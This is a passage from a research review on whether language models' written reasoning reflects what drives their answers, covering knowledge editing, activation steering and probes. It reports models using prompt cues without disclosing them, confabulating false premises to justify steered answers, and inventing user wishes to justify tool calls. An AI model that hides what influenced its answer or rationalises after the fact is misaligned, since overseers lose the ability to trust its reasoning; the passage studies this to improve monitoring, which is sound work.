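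Earlier work had already found incoherent reasoning after editing. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, built a benchmark called ReCoE, in which models have to compare, sort or count things using edited facts. They tested Tülu, a family of Llama-based models that is now well out of date. To analyse failures, they split the probability of the new answer into two parts:

*p*(new answer | question) = *p*(new facts | question) × *p*(new answer | question, new facts)

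The first part is the chance that the model recalls the new facts in its reasoning, and the second is the chance that it then draws the right conclusion. If a model recalls the facts 40% of the time and uses them correctly in half of those cases, it reaches the new answer by this route 20% of the time. This calculation leaves out new answers that the model reaches without recalling the facts, which is the second outcome in the Eiffel Tower table.

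Hua and colleagues called a chain of reasoning coherent if the facts in it supported the final answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 87.4% of chains were coherent before editing, 81.4% after fine-tuning on the new facts, and only 15.1% after editing with MEMIT. The fine-tuned model mostly failed to recall the new facts, while the MEMIT model failed at both recall and coherence and often produced nonsense. Writing out the reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's rate of switching to the new answer from 8.2% to 14.0%, but lowered the MEMIT model's from 8.7% to 2.8%.

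The drop to 15.1% doesn't show that MEMIT makes models conceal their reasons, because when a model produces nonsense, there is no intelligible reasoning to compare with its computation. The benchmark's facts are also less strictly structured than the subject–relation–object statements MEMIT was designed for, which may have made the damage worse.

### When an edit contradicts a picture

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined both the reasoning and the answers of models that reason about images and text. In one case, the model received an image of the Central Library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and an edited fact identifying the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model identified the building as UNAM's and rejected the edited fact.

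The usual score for such edits would not detect this. It is computed by feeding the model the target answer one token at a time and checking whether the model predicts each next token, so the model never writes any reasoning. Huang and colleagues propose a stricter score, Grounded Success, which counts a case only if the answer matches the edit and an LLM judge finds that the reasoning bases the answer on the edited fact. On Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gap between the two scores ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points, depending on the editing method and the kind of image.

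They describe three kinds of failure:

- **Broken format.** After fine-tuning, none of Vision-R1's outputs kept the required separation between reasoning and answer.
- **Rejection.** With the edited fact in the prompt, Vision-R1's Grounded Success was 57.2% when the picture was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it contradicted it. For LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the figures were 99.7% and 92.3%.
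- **Shallow storage.** On another model, Qwen2.5-VL, a method that stores each edit under its exact question scored 91.2% on that question and 0.2% when the wording changed.

Grounded Success is meant to catch cases where reasoning about Paris is followed by the answer "the Tiber", but the results don't show how often that happens because the gap of up to 99 points also includes wrong answers. Isolating the right answers with wrong reasoning would require comparing Grounded Success with the share of correct answers in the same outputs. The judge's standard is also unclear, since the fine-tuned Vision-R1 scored up to 68.7% although none of its outputs had a properly marked reasoning section, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 99.7% with no explicit reasoning to inspect.

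When the model rejects the edit, the edit has failed, but that isn't a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The model wrote that the picture showed a different library and answered accordingly, so as far as anyone can tell from the text, the reason it gave was its actual reason.

### Teaching a model to reason from the new fact

Several groups have responded by training models to use edited facts in their reasoning. Gao and colleagues first place each new fact in a short background story. The model then writes questions that require the fact as a middle step, such as what the slogan is of the company that a newly appointed chief executive leads. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with the story in its prompt. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's output, mostly without seeing the story, and therefore has to store the new fact in its weights in a usable form.

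The table gives portability for Qwen3-32B when it reasons before answering. The last two rows differ in whether the student learned only the teacher's answers or also its reasoning.

| Training | FictBio | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5% | 27.1% |
| Multi-step questions, answers only | 94.4% | 43.6% |
| Multi-step questions, reasoning and answers | 89.8% | 83.0% |

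Training on answers alone was enough for realistic updates. For counterfactual updates, the student trained only on answers achieved 89.0% portability without reasoning but 43.6% with it. In one reasoning chain, it generated the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the information it had learned before the edit. Training on the teacher's reasoning largely prevented such reversals.

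The background stories also mattered. When the teacher received only the new fact, without a story, it sometimes wrote that the user wanted it to use a fact that conflicted with the real world. A student trained on this text learned to treat the fact as a temporary instruction. The teacher's remark was probably a faithful account of why it gave the new answer, but it was bad training text for the edit.

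Other methods keep the new facts outside the weights and train the model to reason from them. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) retrieve the relevant fact for each question. They train the model first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. On the CounterFact benchmark, Llama3-8B trained this way gave the new fact 93.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for AlphaEdit and 64.4% for ROME. With reworded questions, the figures were 89.5%, 81.8% and 61.4%. Retrieval without the training reached only 55.1% on the original questions.

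Huang and colleagues also combine retrieval with training. In their worked examples for pictures that contradict the edit, the reasoning notes the conflict and then follows the edited fact. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for mentioning the fact and for using a word such as "however" or "despite". Grounded Success on these pictures rose to 96.9%. On multi-step questions with such pictures, the reasoning used the edited entity 96.9% of the time, but the final answer was right only 40.8% of the time. This resembles the third outcome for the Eiffel Tower, where the reasoning has the right city but the answer has the wrong river.

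The training also makes Grounded Success harder to interpret, because the model learns to write the kind of sentence the judge checks for, whether or not that sentence affects the answer. Korbak and colleagues' concern about rewarding the appearance of reasoning applies here.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, edit the reasoning itself. For the river question, the original model would first answer "the Seine" and then write a chain of reasoning to explain it. The method searches the list of new facts for any that conflict with a step in the chain. When it finds that the tower is in Rome, a second model, trained to edit chains, rewrites the reasoning to lead to the Tiber. The original model then reads the new chain and answers again.

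The model wrote the first chain after its answer, as a justification, so the chain may not show how it arrived at "the Seine". But the method works only if the model follows the rewritten chain when it gives its final answer. On two benchmarks, the method had the best result in six of eight comparisons and the second best in the other two. This is indirect evidence that the models' answers often depend on the text they read, although the prompt told them to pay particular attention to it.

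### What edit scores say about faithfulness

The editing studies above score answers, and some also judge the text of the reasoning, but neither kind of score shows whether the answer depended on that text. Zaman and Srivastava ran corruption tests on edited models, but they compared two explanations given to the same edited model, not the same model before and after an edit. These studies therefore do not show whether editing a fact makes a model's reasoning more or less faithful.

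Edit scores can still give a minimum for how often reasoning changes the answer. Reliability measures whether the model produces the new fact, and portability measures whether its answers to related questions fit that fact. The minimum is the difference between either score with reasoning and the same score without it. With AlphaEdit on FictBio, Qwen3-32B gave the new fact 96.5% of the time without reasoning and 17.5% with it, so reasoning must have changed the answer to at least 79% of the questions.

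That figure would be misleading as a faithfulness score. Before the edit, the model presumably gave the old fact both with and without reasoning, so the chain changed few answers. A version of the early-answering test that compares an empty chain with a full one would then show a huge rise in faithfulness after the edit, even if the model still used its reasoning in the same way. The rise would occur because the edit changed the answer the model gives without reasoning, while the chain still leads it to the old one.

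A direct test would alter the written reasoning on the river question and leave the edit in place. Suppose the edited model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and answers "the Tiber". A researcher could replace "Rome" with "Vienna" in the reasoning and remove the later steps. If the model now answers "the Danube", its answer depends on the written reasoning. If it still answers "the Tiber", the new fact is probably affecting the answer without going through the written reasoning, unless the model corrected the altered step. Vienna is a better replacement than Paris because, with Paris, the answer "the Seine" could come from either the altered text or the old fact.

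## What does the reasoning say when a model is steered toward another answer?

Unlike a knowledge edit, activation steering doesn't give a model a new fact to state as its reason, so the chain of thought must either support the steered answer some other way or contradict it.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines how steering a model toward another answer affects its written reasoning. It covers five open models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). None is a reasoning model, and all are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits an ordering puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples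 and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

### From two averages to a steering vector

The researchers ran each model on 500 training questions per task and recorded its activations at the final colon, before it had written any reasoning. They averaged these activations separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

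*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

This vector works as both a probe and a steering vector. To predict the answer to a new question, the researchers measure how closely its activation points in the direction of *w*, using cosine similarity. To steer the model, they add *αw* to one layer's activation at every token after the colon, where *α* is the strength. A positive *α* pushes toward yes and a negative one toward no. (Researchers can build vectors for other behaviours in the same way, including acknowledgement of a hint.)

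Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 2) before a no. Then *w* is the difference, (2, −1), and adding it once (a strength of 1) turns the average "no" activation into the average "yes" one. Cox and colleagues used strengths from 2 to 20, so even the lowest strength moved the activation by twice that difference.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

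The table shows the probes' AUC on 500 new questions per task. AUC is another name for the AUROC used with BonaFide. Here it is the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. If two "yes" cases score 0.4 and 0.1 and two "no" cases score 0.2 and −0.3, the "yes" case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
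|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probes predict the model's own answers, not just the correct ones. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers almost perfectly, even though the model got only 67% of them right with a chain of thought. A perfect detector of anachronisms would often have given a different answer from the model's.

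Writing out the reasoning helped most, on average, on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers during the chain of thought. The results for individual models don't fit this explanation well. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, the largest gain of the five models, but its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its answers were the hardest to predict, perhaps because weak models answer these puzzles erratically.

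An answer that a probe can read early can still change. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a chain that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions changed, even though the models could answer those questions without written reasoning.

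### Messi the basketball player

Cox and colleagues steered a model toward the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. One question was whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Without steering, the model states a true premise and correctly answers no. When steered toward yes at strength 8, it writes that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answers yes.

As a control, the researchers steered the models along random directions perpendicular to *w* and equal in length. The probe direction changed more answers than the random directions for every model and task. The difference was largest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, where random steering changed fewer answers. At high strengths, random steering still changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if a damaged model starts guessing between two options. Many outputs at these strengths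 also contained no readable answer, so most of the tests stopped before reaching a strength of 20.

GPT-5-mini then judged chains of thought that had ended in the wrong answer, checking whether any premise was false and whether the answer followed from the premises.

| | Answer follows | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | sound reasoning | non-entailment |
| Some premise false | confabulation | hallucination |

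The Messi case is confabulation. In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. Hallucination includes incoherent text. For example, one chain of thought about whether an action was appropriate described the action as a "choyevness".

To check the judge's consistency, the researchers had it label 200 of the cases a second time, and the labels matched in 81.5% of them. In the first round, it labelled 108 of the 200 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. The paper's abstract mentions only confabulation and non-entailment, but hallucination was more common than both together in this sample. Hallucination also became more common as steering grew stronger, so the steering had probably damaged much of the reasoning the judge read.

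### What produced the wrong answer?

Cox and colleagues argue that general damage can't explain confabulation, because the model has to choose a falsehood that supports the steered answer. This argument is good for cases like Messi's, where only certain false statements would help, but weaker for the category as a whole. A wrong answer can't follow from true premises, so any readable argument for one must contain a false premise, a faulty inference or both. Ordinary mistakes would therefore fall into the same three categories. The paper doesn't report how steered mistakes compare with those the same models make without steering, which would be the informative comparison.

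Some of the examples look like ordinary mistakes. For instance, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered at strength 2, wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and the judge labelled this confabulation. Because the models' output was partly random, some answers would have changed even without steering.

Cox and colleagues take the non-entailment cases as evidence against the idea that steering changes answers only by changing the chain of thought. However, the steering was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it may simply have made the word "yes" more likely at that point. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer begins.

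When a model confabulates, the false premise may have helped cause the answer. When Cox and colleagues translated the steering vectors into words, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A push toward "plausible" might therefore change what the model recalls about Messi before it reaches an answer. The sentence about basketball would then be an accurate statement of the false information the model was using, although it would leave out why that information was false. One could test this by giving the steered chain of thought to the unsteered model. If the unsteered model then answers yes, the text is enough to produce the wrong answer.

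In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, steering had almost no more effect than steering in random directions. The probes also predicted its answers less well, except on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. But the method may not suit this model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

### Decisions to act

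Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were easier to steer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these models decide to call a tool, such as a weather service, before they start reasoning. It used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include requests that the available tools can't fulfil.

Probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning but was nearly perfect by the end. The decision the probe predicted at the start matched the one at the end more than 80% of the time, so the models may have revised their decisions in a fair number of cases.

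The researchers built steering vectors as Cox and colleagues did, using the averages for runs with and without a tool call. The table shows how many decisions changed at the highest steering strength, out of 100 requests in each case.

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered toward a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
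| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they used a vector for an unrelated true/false decision, with activations of similar size. This vector changed no decisions, a cleaner result than Cox and colleagues got with random directions.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. The unsteered model explains that it can't play music. When steered toward calling a tool, the model notes the same problem, then reasons that the user must want this tool and sets the volume to 100.

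Two LLM judges compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on a category for 161 of the decisions that changed toward a call. In 108 of these, the steered response invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in 48 it noted an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering changed decisions away from a call, the judges agreed on 88, of which only 4 involved invention. More often, the response contained long hesitation or wavered between options. For example, when a user requested a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B's reasoning raised doubts about whether the city's name needed a state, and the response ended with a request for more details.

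The task may explain part of this contrast. A tool call needs specific settings, so a model steered into an unjustified call often has to make some up, but it can decline a call without inventing anything. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction, which could have made them more likely to see rationalisation.

In experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, steering Qwen3-4B toward a tool call at the highest strength on When2Call changed 62% of its decisions when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it didn't. Steering was also more effective with reasoning on BFCL, in both directions. These results are evidence against the paper's suggestion that the chain of thought often serves to justify a decision already made. If the reasoning were only a justification, removing it should make little difference. The steering probably works partly by changing the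 reasoning, although a longer response also gives it more tokens to act on.

Models tend to defend answers and tool calls that were changed from outside. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that reasoning models also defended an internally altered belief about what the user had asked for.

Models sometimes resist steering openly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B was steered off topic, it sometimes interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the original topic. It did so explicitly only 3.8% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

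### When the text lags behind the answer

Researchers can also track an unsteered model's answer as it reasons. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At each point in a chain of thought, they predicted the final answer by reading the activations so far with a probe, making the model answer immediately, and having an LLM monitor look for a conclusion in the text. They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it.

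On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers compare how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, respectively, so that model's text also lagged somewhat on hard questions. A constant gap in accuracy would not show up in this measure, because parallel curves have the same slope.

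When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. A model could be checking an answer it already favours, so the delay in stating it doesn't make the text false. But a reader would think the model was less settled on an answer than it was.

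The checking can change which option the model favors. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90% while DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning from the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model began using the rules of Python 3, which the question had specified, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Steps that backtrack or reconsider occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in chains of thought where the probe stayed at least 90% confident, compared with 4.5 in the rest. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty. However, they found no consistent link between when the text changes direction and when the probe's prediction changes.

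### Early answers can change

A probe applied during a chain of thought may also detect a word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes at the token just before a model named a wrong candidate. On a synthetic reasoning task with Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. But with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using the kind of probe that Boppana and colleagues used, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. The problem is less serious for Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the activations before the reasoning starts.

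A model that can answer correctly before reasoning may not do so consistently once it begins to reason. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, interrupted three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as they worked on four- and six-digit additions. The models often answered correctly before any reasoning, did much worse partway through, and recovered near the end. At the halfway point, at most 18.8% of the runs in any condition had reached a correct answer that stayed correct at every later interruption. An interrupted model may report the intermediate sum it has just written, as Dalton notes, so the dip doesn't mean that it has lost the answer.

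Dalton's probes could also detect from the activations whether a column of the sum would carry a one, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction affected the answer no more than pushing them along control directions did.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives weak evidence that models can overturn an answer they initially favour. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it nearly always chose to walk, which would leave the car behind. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", a second model trained to interpret activations had read "walk" just before the answer. Qwen3-8B may have switched late, or the second model's reading may have been wrong.

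### How far steering results carry over

Steering is much stronger than the differences between ordinary runs. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, steering by four times the average gap between runs with and without a tool call changed only 6 to 16% of decisions when the model reasoned first. A model's natural lean toward one answer may therefore have less influence than the main reported figures suggest. The comparison isn't exact, because a natural lean can be present in many layers at once, while the steering acts on one.

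Steering may also change how the model works. Kang and colleagues suspect that altering a written step does this. In one of their addition experiments, GPT-OSS-20B followed an altered number in its working 21% of the time. This rose to 73% when the researchers made the model use the attention patterns from unaltered runs, so that it took in information as it normally would. They also cite earlier work in which changing a representation the model doesn't normally use activated a dormant pathway and changed the output. Steering could do the same, in which case its effect on the answer wouldn't show what the model uses in ordinary runs.

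The steering experiments show that a model can write a fluent argument for an answer that steering has made more likely. They can't show how often this happens without steering, because the researchers chose the wrong answer and steered the model toward it. Agreement between an early probe and the final answer can't show this either, since sound reasoning often confirms a correct first guess. Unsteered runs in which the probe predicts a wrong answer before the reasoning begins would provide more useful evidence. Researchers could count how often the model corrects that answer in its reasoning and how often it invents support for it.

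## Can steering make reasoning more faithful?

The steering vectors in those experiments pushed a model toward a particular answer. Other researchers have tried to push models toward faithful reasoning, whatever the answer. They build the vector in much the same way, but from faithful and unfaithful chains of thought instead of "yes" and "no" answers. The result therefore depends on the test used to label the chains.

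Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage in steering over training. Training can teach a model to omit revealing information from its chain of thought. Steering acts only while the model runs, so it can't teach the model to do this.

### Editing attention heads

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave each chain an early-answering score, based on the probability of the final answer, and labelled the chains above the median faithful and the rest unfaithful. For every attention head in the model, they trained a probe to predict this label from the head's activations on the question. They then picked the 2, 4 or 8 heads that best predicted faithfulness and changed the output of each one while the model ran:

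new output = old output + *α* *σ* *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction the probe learned, *σ* is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and *α* is the steering strength (0.25, 0.5 or 1). Multiplying by *σ* keeps the edit in proportion to that variation.

Before editing, the model got 49% of AQuA's algebra questions right, with a faithfulness score of 0.627, and 57% of TruthfulQA's questions right, with a score of 0.232. The edits raised faithfulness only marginally and tended to lower accuracy. None of the nine combinations of strength and number of heads improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both datasets. The best heads, number of heads and strength also differed between datasets, so settings tuned on one were of little use on another.

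The labels may explain much of this. Splitting the chains at the median makes "faithful" relative to the dataset. Given the two average scores, a chain with a score of 0.4 would probably count as unfaithful on AQuA and faithful on TruthfulQA. Early answering also gives low scores when a model can answer without its chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting hard questions. Pushing the activations toward those of a hard question wouldn't necessarily make the model rely more on what it writes.

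Ley and colleagues had more success changing the prompt. When they added worked examples whose reasoning had scored well, faithfulness rose with almost every method they used to choose the examples, but accuracy often fell.

Steering is a more demanding test than probing because a direction can predict faithful reasoning without producing it. *ChainSearch* (2026) criticises earlier work on correct reasoning for using probes only to decide when a model should stop writing, because without steering, that work does not show whether models know when they are right.

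### Steering a model to mention the hint

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, later used cue tests to label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. They found directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models that partly distinguish the two. Steering recovered monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from synthetic text worked about as well as those built from the model's own output.

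Nguyen and colleagues explain that the 46% is a share of the chains that were unfaithful before steering. This was the best result, not the typical one, because the figure is reported as "up to" 46%. The collateral effects are chains that got worse, and the 5% is presumably a share of the chains that were faithful before steering.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how widely such steering works. They used three open models (Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B) and four cues much like those in Young's studies: the Stanford professor, the tags, the grader and the unauthorised access. Each cue pointed to a wrong option.

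The experiments used all four cues on GPQA's science questions, but only the professor cue on MMLU and BBH. Each combination of model, cue and dataset had between 129 and 165 test questions.

They also built the vector in four ways. For the first, they took the difference between the average activations in chains that mentioned the cue and in chains that didn't. For the second, they did the same with template sentences instead of the model's own chains. For the other two, they adjusted the vector step by step until the steered model became likely to write a chosen text, which was either an acknowledgment of the specific cue or only a statement that the model would consider the hints in the problem.

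Steering reliably raised acknowledgement only in Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, the rate rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU and 10 on BBH. On GPQA, it rose by 7 points averaged over the four cues, mostly because of an 18-point rise for the unauthorised-access cue. It rose by 6 points or less for each of the other three. In the smaller models, the rate changed little overall.

The table shows the rates before and after steering with the first kind of vector. The last column, cue use multiplied by hidden cue use, is the share of all questions on which the model chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue.

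| Model and questions | Cue use | Acknowledgement | Hidden cue use | Hidden use, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, four cues | 63% → 64% | 52% → 51% | 39% → 40% | 25% → 26% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, four cues | 41% → 41% | 47% → 48% | 46% → 41% | 19% → 17% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, four cues | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% | 34% → 29% |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% | 10% → 2% |

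On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B used the cue without mentioning it in its written reasoning on about 10% of questions before steering and about 2% afterwards. This improvement did not come from the model following the cue much more often. On GPQA, the same model still used a cue without mentioning it on 29% of all questions after steering.

Accuracy changed little in most settings, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. The largest drop, 7 points, came with Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering also improved faithfulness the most. That drop is only about 11 questions out of 160, but better disclosure may still reduce accuracy somewhat. Degenerate outputs became 2 to 3 points more common on average. Their rate could hardly have fallen, because the researchers had kept only questions on which the unsteered model wrote normal text.

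### Why the headline figures don't compare

It would be a mistake to set the 46% from Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots beside the 26 points from Nguyen and colleagues. The first figure counts gains among chains that were unfaithful at the start and leaves losses to a separate figure. The second subtracts losses from gains and divides by all chains. The two are related by

net change = recovery rate × share silent at first − loss rate × share acknowledging at first

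Suppose steering recovers 46% of the silent chains and spoils 5% of the others. If 60% of chains were silent at first, the net gain is 0.46 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.40, or about 26 points. If only 10% were silent, the net gain is 0.46 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.1 points.

A recovery rate can be misleading on its own, as converting the results for Gemma-3 12B the other way shows. With the professor cue on GPQA, steering added a mention to 22% of all chains and removed one from 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. Since 45% of chains didn't mention the cue at first, the recovery rate was 0.22 / 0.45, or 49%. This is slightly higher than 46%, but steering also removed the mention from 29% of the chains that originally had one. On MMLU, the recovery rate was about 76% and the loss rate about 5%.

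The two sets of results would still differ in other ways after conversion. Nguyen and colleagues include questions on which the cue never affected the answer, and the two studies used different models.

### A vector from one setting works in another

Unlike the edited attention heads, the vectors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments transferred well between cues and datasets. A vector built from one cue raised acknowledgement of another cue about as much as a vector built for that second cue, and the same was true across datasets. For Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on BBH or MMLU had no effect on those datasets but had a small positive effect on GPQA.

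The vector's effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied it. When they transferred a vector to a new setting, its effect there correlated strongly with that of the vector built for that setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its own effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are inflated because the researchers measured both effects against the same unsteered answers. When they used separate halves of the test questions for the two effects, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, partly because the halves were small and noisy.

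The method of building the vector also made little difference. On MMLU, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgement by 24 to 28 points. On GPQA, however, the vectors from the two step-by-step methods were almost perpendicular to those from the two averaging methods. Steering strength didn't make much difference either, over the range the researchers tried.

This could mean that many directions encourage a model to comment on its prompt, or that almost any steering vector of this length would do so. Steering with random vectors of the same length could distinguish the two, but the experiments didn't include it. Disruption alone is an unlikely explanation for the MMLU result, because it should remove many mentions as well as add them, and steering added a mention to 29% of chains while removing one from only 3%.

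Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layer is another weakness. For each setting, they steered the layer whose probe best predicted acknowledgement on the test questions. The probes had more input activations than training examples, so they fitted the training data perfectly in every case, and their test scores didn't predict how well steering worked. The chosen layer also varied between datasets. For Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue, it was layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU and 15 for GPQA, so the differences between datasets may partly be differences between layers. The transfer results ease this worry somewhat, since the vector built at layer 3 for BBH also worked on MMLU.

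### Mentioning a cue without using it

A model that mentions the cue more often may not be reasoning more faithfully. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain can omit a hint and still be faithful. A steered model may also mention a cue that had nothing to do with its answer, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Their figures for Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue show which kinds of responses the new mentions appeared in. The shares below are approximate because they come from rounded rates.

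| Share of all questions | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the professor, chooses the cued answer | 22% → 33% | 40% → 39% |
| Mentions the professor, chooses another answer | 40% → 56% | 15% → 23% |
| No mention, chooses the cued answer | 10% → 2% | 26% → 23% |
| No mention, chooses another answer | 28% → 9% | 19% → 15% |

More than half of the increase in acknowledgement on MMLU, and all of it on GPQA, came from chains that did not end in the cued answer. The acknowledgement rate alone therefore makes steering appear to have fixed more hidden influence than it did.

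These extra mentions may be accurate. A model that writes "the professor says D, but the calculation gives C" may have considered the professor's view and rejected it. But it may also have added the remark without giving the professor's view any weight.

A model may choose the cued answer without being influenced by the cue. Without a cue, Gemma-3 12B answered 81% of the MMLU questions and 34% of the GPQA questions correctly. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would have chosen the cued option without the cue about 6% of the time on MMLU and 22% on GPQA. Under that assumption, Bürger and colleagues' correction for chance implies that the cue influenced at least 80% of the cued answers on MMLU and at least 67% on GPQA.

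A faithful model would acknowledge the cue at least that often when it chose the cued answer. Gemma-3 12B did so in 69% of such cases on MMLU before steering and 95% afterwards. On GPQA, the figures were 61% and 63%. By this rough estimate, steering corrected a clear shortfall on MMLU, though some of the added acknowledgements may be for answers the cue didn't affect. On GPQA, the shortfall was smaller than the 39% hidden-use rate, and steering barely changed it.

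The scoring method makes false credit more likely. A single model, GPT-5-nano, labelled every chain, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement or a second judge. Its instructions were to accept any reference to a professor, whether or not the tested model followed the professor's advice. Young's loose and strict standards gave the most different results for this cue. For the tags, which include a success rate, the judge was also told to accept a reference to "percentage statistics", which an ordinary calculation might contain.

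A stricter experiment would keep only the questions on which the cue changes the answer over repeated runs, and check whether the steered chain of thought includes the cue as a reason for the answer. It would also include questions with an irrelevant remark in the prompt. If steering made the model mention that remark just as often, the vector would be increasing mentions of anything in the prompt rather than disclosure of what influenced the answer.

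### Steps that drive the answer

A chain of thought can also mislead by including steps that had no influence on the answer. Zhao and colleagues use their True-Thinking Score to identify these decorative steps. Even in the best-scoring model they tested, Nemotron3-Super-120B, nearly 30% of steps on MATH were decorative. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Influential and decorative steps were mixed throughout the chains, so a reader can't skip to the influential ones.

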